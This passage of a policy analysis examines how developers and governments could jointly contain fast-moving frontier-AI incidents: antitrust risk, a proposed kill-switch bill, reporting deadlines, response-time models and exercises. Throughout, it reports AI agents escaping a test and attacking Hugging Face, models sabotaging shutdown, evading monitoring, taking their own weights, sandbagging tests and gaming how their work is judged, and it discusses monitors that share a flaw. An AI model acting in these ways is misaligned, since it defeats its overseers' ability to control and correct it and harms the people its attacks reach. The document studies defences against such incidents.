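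Official reassurance would not protect companies from private lawsuits. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which the complaint calls SpaceXAI. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, and claim that the companies reduced the value of subscriptions by agreeing to slow development, mainly by publicly endorsing Amodei's proposal on the day it appeared. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

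The plaintiffs still have to prove the allegations in the complaint, and public agreement with an essay may fall well short of a contract. But the complaint gives company lawyers a reason for caution. If companies can be sued within a week because their leaders publicly endorsed a proposal, a duty officer who agrees on the phone to withdraw a product will want to know that someone has already approved the measure.

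It is hard to tell how much this caution has reduced cooperation so far. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, testified that members had been careful even in discussing how to identify attempts to copy their models, and had not discussed how to counter them. His testimony suggests that members' joint work against copying is narrower than earlier reports might imply. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' worries in private.

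Most of these witnesses have an interest in the answer. Companies would benefit from an exemption, and the article's authors developed an earlier legislative proposal and advised the sponsors of the Banks and Schiff bill. They concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep companies from cooperating. Anthropic and OpenAI coordinated their response to the encryption findings in December without any publicly known waiver, though they consulted the government closely throughout.

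### Government shutdown orders

A government can avoid the compliance problem by ordering a company to act. A company that obeys an order hasn't made an agreement with its rivals, so it faces much less risk under competition law. The most developed American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face.

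The bill would require large developers to keep the technical means to restrict or shut down their models. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, developers would need to be able to block suspicious accounts, reduce a model's computing power, disable individual capabilities and stop it from processing new requests. After an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order such measures in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Any order would have to be proportionate to the danger, and the company would carry it out on its own systems.

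An order could follow if, for example, a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring or gained unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also qualify. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but it would have to comply in the meantime.

The bill would speed up execution by forcing companies to build the controls in advance, although they could only find out whether the controls worked by running a drill. An order from the secretary would also replace a vote among competitors, but the secretary would first have to hear about the incident, establish that it met the legal definition and consult two other senior officials. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it, which is longer than OpenAI's entire response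 delay of under 12 days in July.

A victim could warn the government sooner, as Hugging Face did when it told law enforcement by 16 July. But the secretary would not have known which company to give an order to, because nobody had yet identified the agents as OpenAI's. The bill probably would not have covered the July attack anyway. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill excludes incidents inside structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. The agents escaped from a test, and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

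The bill also covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in a year. A smaller company's model could cause a serious incident without being covered. An operator also could not switch off a stolen copy of its system, even if the secretary ordered it to.

Fines for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day. In the earlier example, a member had $2 billion at stake and a one-day suspension cost $100 million. A $20 million fine would lower the required probability only from 50% to 40%, so a company that looked only at the money might pay the fine and stay open. But it would also risk public anger and a court order, which may well deter it more than the fine.

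Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use the power quickly. He said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials were more likely to misuse it or create new problems, and that companies might treat the legal requirements as a maximum. The bill's reporting deadline gives some support to his doubt about speed. Misuse would be less likely if an order expired after a few hours unless officials renewed it and published their reasons.

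The secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would also need enough staff. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer asked in November whether the agency had enough people and money for its existing work defending hospitals, water systems and power grids.

On 26 November the bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress took over in January. If it hasn't passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that the Republican Brett Guthrie also backs a kill switch, and Lieu will have more influence in January, when he joins the leadership of a Democratic majority. But President Trump has strongly opposed AI guardrails and could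 veto the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so overriding a veto could take as many as 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

### Reporting duties and networks of institutes

Governments could instead run the response through a single incident agency, which would receive reports, grade incidents and tell companies what to do. Mehta's proposed clearinghouse would do part of this, though it would be voluntary at first. The agency could involve companies that refuse to join a council, and it could call in the police to seize a thief's computers. But every warning would pass through one more office before it reached the company able to act on it.

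Existing reporting duties are too slow for fast-moving incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even under the shorter deadline, most of the harm could occur before anyone outside the company knew. To coordinate containment, an agency would need a preliminary alert within an hour or two, which the developer would be allowed to correct later.

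It is also unclear whether the federal government or the states would be in charge in the United States. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on incident reporting, among other subjects. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors published a revised outline on 19 November that would keep stricter state laws. With a single national duty, a company would not have to notify several offices during an emergency, but state laws might set tighter deadlines than Congress would accept.

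Australia is planning its own reporting duty. If the deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, the duty will shorten only the delay between discovery and reporting. OpenAI hasn't said when it discovered its agent's access to Australia's Medicare portal, so outsiders can't tell whether such a duty would have saved days or months.

A reporting duty in one country also does little for victims in another. A rapid response network of national AI institutes could pass an alert across borders, and it could include countries whose developers would never join an American council. The institutes have technical staff who understand the models and sometimes spot incidents in their own tests, as the British one did. But the network is still only an idea, and expertise doesn't give an institute the power to order a shutdown. An alert from abroad would have to reach a developer's duty officer,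 who would still have to decide whether it was credible enough to act on.

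## Whether a joint body can act within hours

A council, a registry and a network of institutes are all open to the same objection, that they would be too slow to matter. The sceptic's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The incidents that matter do most of their harm within hours.
2. To affect an incident, a joint body must learn of it, agree on a measure and carry it out.
3. These steps take longer than the harm does.
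4. A joint body therefore cannot affect the outcome.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. Even if most of the harm happens before a joint body acts, the body can still prevent the rest. In an incident that would cost $10 billion, preventing the last tenth saves $1 billion, far more than the body costs to run. But a sceptic can make the weaker claim that a joint body would usually make little difference, which is harder to answer.

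### How much harm comes in the first hours

*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a forum essay, contrasts industrial accidents, which unfold over hours or days, with AI failures that could spread through connected networks in minutes. The claim about AI failures is a forecast, but some harms are clearly that fast. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte file of model weights in about 13 minutes, and no council could get the copy back.

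Copying the model is only the first harm, however. The thief still has to find computers to run it on, and may use it or pass it on for months. An incident can do more damage as it spreads than it did at the start, and it can recur if nobody removes its cause. OpenAI's agents, for example, got out again in July, a day after the company resumed its tests.

On 14 May 2022, a gunman shot and killed ten people in Buffalo, New York, and streamed the attack live on Twitch. Twitch cut the stream within two minutes of the attack's start, but copies soon had over three million views on other sites, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online*. Some links stayed on Facebook for up to nine hours, and Twitter still had clips after more than 24. The Project campaigns for platforms to remove such material faster, so it had reason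 to stress their failures. A joint body of platforms could not have saved the victims, but it could have limited the spread of the video.

How much a late response can achieve depends on how the harm grows. Suppose the harm starts at one unit and doubles every six hours. It reaches 16 units after a day and 4,096 after three days, with half of that total arising in the last six hours. A response that stopped the growth after a day would prevent 4,080 of the 4,096 units, or 99.6%, even though every six hours of delay doubles the damage.

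The model breaks down when the harm approaches a ceiling, for example because a worm runs out of vulnerable computers. If the ceiling is *K* times the initial harm, a standard formula for growth that levels off gives

*H*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1) × 2^(−*t*/6))

where *t* is the time in hours. Half of the eventual harm is done after 6 × log₂(*K* − 1) hours. This is 19 hours if the ceiling is ten times the initial harm, and 40 hours if it is a hundred times. By the end of the first day, 64% of the harm is done in the first case but only 14% in the second. The sceptic is therefore right about incidents that double very quickly or that start close to their ceiling. If harm doubles every hour and can grow a hundredfold, half of it is done in under seven hours.

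Real incidents are less regular. The Conficker worm's recorded break-in attempts doubled roughly every three hours at first, yet most of the feared harm could still be prevented weeks later. The stolen access key that Wiz traced was used little for days before calls surged. A joint body could have missed the start of either incident and still had time to help.

### What the members can settle beforehand

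It seems a joint body would have to wait for information before acting. Chatham House points out that private companies control most of the information about AI systems' behaviour and failures, and that governments cannot coordinate a response to threats they cannot see. A council of developers would have the same problem if the affected member withheld information.

But members can agree on what to do before an incident happens. Chatham House recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements, which negotiators draft in calm times and governments adopt when a crisis makes them politically possible. Its example is a US-led amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The draft was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The example shows that negotiators can prepare a text early and hold it until the right moment, but countries did not adopt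 this one within hours. Developers would have to sign their agreement beforehand, so that an incident would activate it without another negotiation. Chatham House proposes something similar for governments, whose emergency powers would take effect automatically under predefined conditions and remain subject to the courts.

A joint body can also affect an incident through work done before it starts. If one member told the others about a flaw and they all fixed it last month, an attacker who tries to exploit it today will fail against all of them.

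Developers have done little of this preparation so far. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for containing AI systems that escape human control, finds extensive work on prevention but very little on what to do after an escape. *AI Security Priorities* describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised. This evidence supports the sceptic's description of the arrangements of 2026 more than the claim that no joint body could ever be fast enough.

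### One incident under four arrangements

There is plenty of evidence that joint bodies are slow. NATO needed more than a day to approve a statement after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Chatham House expects consensus-based forums to be too slow to respond to an AI crisis, though it values them for establishing common language beforehand.

Internet platforms have a faster body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), through which competing companies share digital fingerprints of terrorist videos so that each can find copies on its own service. On the day of the Buffalo shooting, GIFCT activated its emergency protocol at 4:52 p.m., according to its *Content Incident Protocol Activated in Response to Shooting in Buffalo, New York* (2022). The attack had begun at about 2:30 p.m., so activation took well over two hours, even though the protocol was written for this kind of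 event and the attack was quickly in the news. That would be too slow for an incident that peaks within an hour, but could still limit one that spreads for a day.

The design of a joint body changes its response time by many hours, as a hypothetical incident shows. Suppose attackers find a jailbreak that works on the models of all six members of a council. They use it, through stolen customer accounts, to break into small hospitals' computers. The attack starts at midnight on a Saturday. Mehta warns of such cases, where a jailbreak found against one developer's agents works on similar systems elsewhere before any developer has finished its internal review.

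One member's monitoring raises an alarm after two hours. To stop the attack, all six members have to block the stolen accounts and temporarily suspend their models' use of certain tools. The table gives assumed times for each step, in hours.

| Step | Council deciding unanimously | Committee with delegated authority | Network of duty officers | Automatic triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
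| Attribution | 6 | 1½ | ½ | 0 |
| Notification | 3 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Decision | 6 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Execution | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ |
| **Total** | **18** | **6** | **4½** | **2¼** |
| Typical error | One absent or reluctant member blocks a necessary measure | A few people block innocent customers or go beyond their mandate | Some companies act and others don't | A false alarm, or an attack that nobody anticipated, so nothing starts |

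The council waits until its members know which accounts are involved at each company, and then its representatives consult their lawyers. It also has to reach all six members, which would happen within an hour only about half the time at the answer rate assumed earlier, so the table allows three hours. The committee acts once it has traced a few accounts to the same attackers. The duty officers send one another the warning signs, and each decides for their own company. The triggers respond to the first alarm, but they execute quickly only if engineers have installed and tested the switches in advance.

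Suppose that without any arrangement it would take 36 hours for all six companies to stop the attack. The next table shows how much each arrangement would reduce the harm done in that time.

| How the harm grows | Council | Committee | Duty officers | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six hours, no ceiling | 88% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Doubles every six hours at first, ceiling at 10 times the start | 46% | 79% | 82% | 86% |
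| Doubles every hour at first, ceiling at 100 times the start | 0% | 61% | 81% | 95% |

When harm doubles every hour, the unanimous council votes only after the damage is done, as the sceptic argues. A committee could still prevent more than half the harm in the same incident. When harm grows more slowly, replacing the council with a committee helps far more than replacing the committee with automatic triggers, so developers would have little reason to accept the triggers' false alarms in those cases.

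These percentages assume that every company acts and that the measure works. The duty officers' result depends most on the first assumption, because nobody can overrule a company that declines, and the attackers can move to that company's models. The developers could combine the arrangements, using triggers for single accounts, duty officers for warnings and a committee for suspensions. The council would then only review actions already taken.

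An order can be carried out quickly when it is clear who has the authority to give it. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* draws this lesson from the mid-2026 shutdown of Anthropic's model Fable 5, which it says showed that Washington could switch off the most powerful models overnight. But that case involved one government and one company, so rivals didn't have to agree, and the article describes the shutdown as chaotic.

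The table's weakest assumption is that detection takes two hours. In July, 11 days passed between the escape of OpenAI's agents and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. If detection took that long here, the companies would have stopped the attack separately before any of the four arrangements had started. This is the sceptic's strongest argument, but it concerns monitoring inside companies. A company responding alone would be just as late, so abolishing the joint body would not save time.

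### When attribution takes days

The invented incident also assumes that the companies can trace the accounts within hours. Hugging Face needed at least a week to learn whose agents had attacked it, and attribution might take longer in a larger crisis.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how officials and analysts handled such uncertainty in a crisis game at RAND, an American research organisation. RAND ran the same scenario four times with different groups, 50 people in all, who played the heads of US departments advising the president. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents beyond anyone's control had carried it out.

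The players' preferred responses depended on whom they suspected, and many were incompatible. Players who blamed China wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan, while responding to a rogue AI would have required rapid cooperation with China to shut down networks. So the players looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

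Developers could adopt the same principle by separating containment from attribution. If attribution takes three days in the invented incident and the council refuses to act without it, the total time rises from 18 hours to 84. The six companies would have stopped the attack on their own long before then. If the council votes on containment without waiting for attribution, the total time falls to 12 hours. Harm that doubles every six hours would reach four times its initial level after 12 hours, compared with eight times after 18.

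Some measures make sense for developers whatever the source of an incident turns out to be, including searching their logs, replacing exposed keys, preserving evidence and blocking accounts that victims have seen in an attack. Suspending a service for a long time is harder to justify when developers don't know how it is connected to the incident. If the companies contain an incident without identifying its source, the source can also attack again, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July. The companies therefore need to keep investigating after they have taken emergency measures.

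### A proposal for the first 72 hours

Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, suggests how people could divide the work while they are still unsure what happened. The author posted it on a forum on 5 August as an early-stage proposal meant to attract criticism. It deals with a laboratory that suspects its model has produced a new, working way to break into software and has evaded monitoring, before the public knows anything about it. The tasks change as the hours pass:

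- **Hours 0 to 6:** The laboratory saves its logs, records which versions of the model and tests were involved, and limits access to the evidence. It pauses access to the model where possible and keeps what staff observed separate from what they think it means.
- **Hours 6 to 24:** The laboratory writes a preliminary report that ranks the possible explanations and gives its confidence in each. An independent evaluator examines the evidence and can recommend safeguards before the analysis is complete.
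- **Hours 24 to 48:** More experts assess how easily the behaviour could recur or spread. Accountable officials decide whether to halt access, warn similar laboratories, send details to the maintainers of the vulnerable software or contact foreign governments.
- **Hours 48 to 72:** The laboratory and officials tell the public what it needs to know, but restrict details that would help others repeat the attack. If the incident may involve another country, they use an existing technical channel before publicly blaming anyone.

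The early focus on evidence is sensible, because a company under commercial pressure may settle on a reassuring explanation and lose the material that would disprove it. Bringing in an outside evaluator on the first day guards against the same risk. Xiyue also wants governments to assign the power to diagnose and the power to decide separately, before an incident. Experts can say how likely a flaw is to spread, but they have no special authority to decide what losses society should accept.

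But for a fast-moving incident, the warning to other laboratories comes too late. If harm doubles every six hours, it grows from 16 to 256 times its initial level during the second day, when officials are to decide on the warning. A warning has little downside, so the laboratory's duty officer should be able to send one, marked as unconfirmed, within the first six hours. The proposal does not rule this out, since Xiyue describes the periods as shifts in emphasis rather than strict phases.

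Rival developers also have only a small part in the plan, as possible recipients of a warning. Xiyue thinks the main thing missing is a trusted connection, set up in advance, between the laboratory, the evaluator, the officials who can act and the institutions that oversee them. The plan would suit an incident inside one laboratory, but in the hospital attack the other five companies would have to act too.

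Proposals for government-led responses can have the same timing problem. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime (2025)* would require developers to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. If a developer took the full 24 hours, the harm in the doubling example would already be 16 times its initial level when the agency was first notified.

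### What exercises have measured

Exercises could replace assumed times like these with measured ones, but published accounts of AI exercises contain mostly judgements and lessons. RAND designed its game to find out what information, capabilities and plans the players wanted. Each run lasted two hours and the scenario jumped ahead by a week, so the game could not measure how long a real group would take to respond.

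CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has held two exercises on AI security incidents with companies, federal agencies and international participants. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* says they were meant to find opportunities to share information and work together, and the agency planned to use the lessons in a playbook. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes a simulation closer to the problem of joint response. Participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference. This was also a discussion exercise, which IST ran under time pressure, rather than a test of emergency systems.

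Exercises outside AI give the sceptic some support. In a Canadian exercise on attacks against computer and physical systems, players had "minimal interaction" with each other despite having organised working groups, according to the official report quoted by The Logic. Company teams also had trouble working with emergency-management authorities. Planners from the participating organisations had already had to spend several hours a month building the event together, according to Public Safety Canada's *Cyber-Physical Capstone Exercise After-Action Report*. However, the organisers had shifted the scenario towards a more purely digital attack with fewer connections between sectors, which may have given the players less reason to talk to one another.

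Delays can begin inside a single company. WaterISAC's *Cyber Resilience* relays findings from an exercise in the American health sector, where friction between security staff, lawyers and the people responsible for sharing information was a major topic. If a developer's lawyers and engineers don't discuss the limits of sharing until an incident is under way, a direct line to other companies will not save much time.

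The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs exercises called ConvEx-1 to check whether national contact points are available day and night and how quickly they respond. Contact has to be established within a set time, and the IAEA also confirms the registered contact details. ConvEx-1 tests only notification. Monthly calls to a council's duty officers would do the same, and would show whether half an hour is a realistic assumption. Larger exercises can test later steps. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, the World Health Organization's Polaris II exercise in April 2026 tested the flow of information, the movement of staff and coordination across borders.

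GIFCT's *Handbook on Measuring and Evaluating Incident Response Online* (2023) recommends recording how long the organisation takes to activate its protocol, how many fingerprints members share and how long companies take to act on content. In an emergency in September 2022, GIFCT activated the protocol at 9:06 p.m. and ended it at 3:04 p.m. the next day, almost 18 hours later. GIFCT (2022) reported that members added fingerprints of about 49 videos and one image during that time. These figures show that competitors can keep up a joint response overnight, but not how many copies the platforms removed because of it, which one would need to know to judge the effect on harm.

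Such emergencies are also rare. GIFCT's *Incident Response* records three uses of this protocol between October 2019 and May 2022, too few for its staff to rely on real cases for practice. GIFCT has since replaced the protocol with one that still requires several steps before activation, as its *Incident Response Activity* describes. These steps reduce the risk of a false alarm, but a council would have to measure how much time they take.

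The Frontier Model Forum states that organisations with playbooks, tested procedures and existing relationships respond better than those that build them under pressure. This is very likely true, but the Forum's brief gives no measurements. A developers' council could obtain them by timing each step of its night-time drills. *AI Security Priorities* adds that exercises should clarify who has authority to decide, which could matter more than saving another minute on phone calls.

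### Using AI agents in the response

One reply to the sceptic is that people in a joint response could leave some of the work to AI agents. Hugging Face did this in July. According to the company, its monitoring system used a language model to sort security signals, and the links between those signals revealed the intrusion. AI agents then quickly analysed the attack. In a joint response, agents could compare warning signs across companies' logs, draft alerts and call duty officers until someone answered.

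AI agents would speed up detection and attribution more than decisions. An agent can present the evidence in a minute, but a company may still want a person to approve suspending a large customer. Faster detection achieves little if staff let the activity continue, as OpenAI's staff did after the alarm in June.

The main objection is that the responding agents may share the fault they are supposed to contain. If a jailbreak works on every leading model, an attacker may be able to use it on the agents that read the attack logs. If a developer has lost control of one version of its model, another version may misjudge the evidence in the same way. Mehta cites research in which models deliberately did worse on tests they recognised, and other work in which deceptive behaviour survived safety training. These findings come from particular experimental settings, but they are a reason not to let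 a suspect model investigate itself.

Agreement among agents is weak evidence when they have similar training or rely on each other's messages. In the July incident, according to Simon, many of OpenAI's agents acted on the same mistaken belief about how their work would be judged.

A shared flaw greatly reduces the benefit of a second monitor. Suppose two AI monitors each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1% of attacks. If a shared flaw makes both miss the same 5% of attacks, and their other errors are independent, both miss 5.3%. Adding a third monitor with the same flaw could not bring this below 5%.

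A joint body has an advantage here because its members build different models, so one developer could use another's model to check its own agents. Even competing models share some weaknesses, though, and the affected company would have to send a rival its logs, which may contain customers' data and working keys. Running the rival's model on the affected company's own computers would avoid this, but developers rarely let competitors hold the weights of their best models. Hugging Face recommends preparing for incidents by choosing and testing a capable model that can run on one's own systems. A developer could let such a model read logs and raise alarms, but leave the power to suspend services with its duty officer or with simple triggers that do not depend on a language model.
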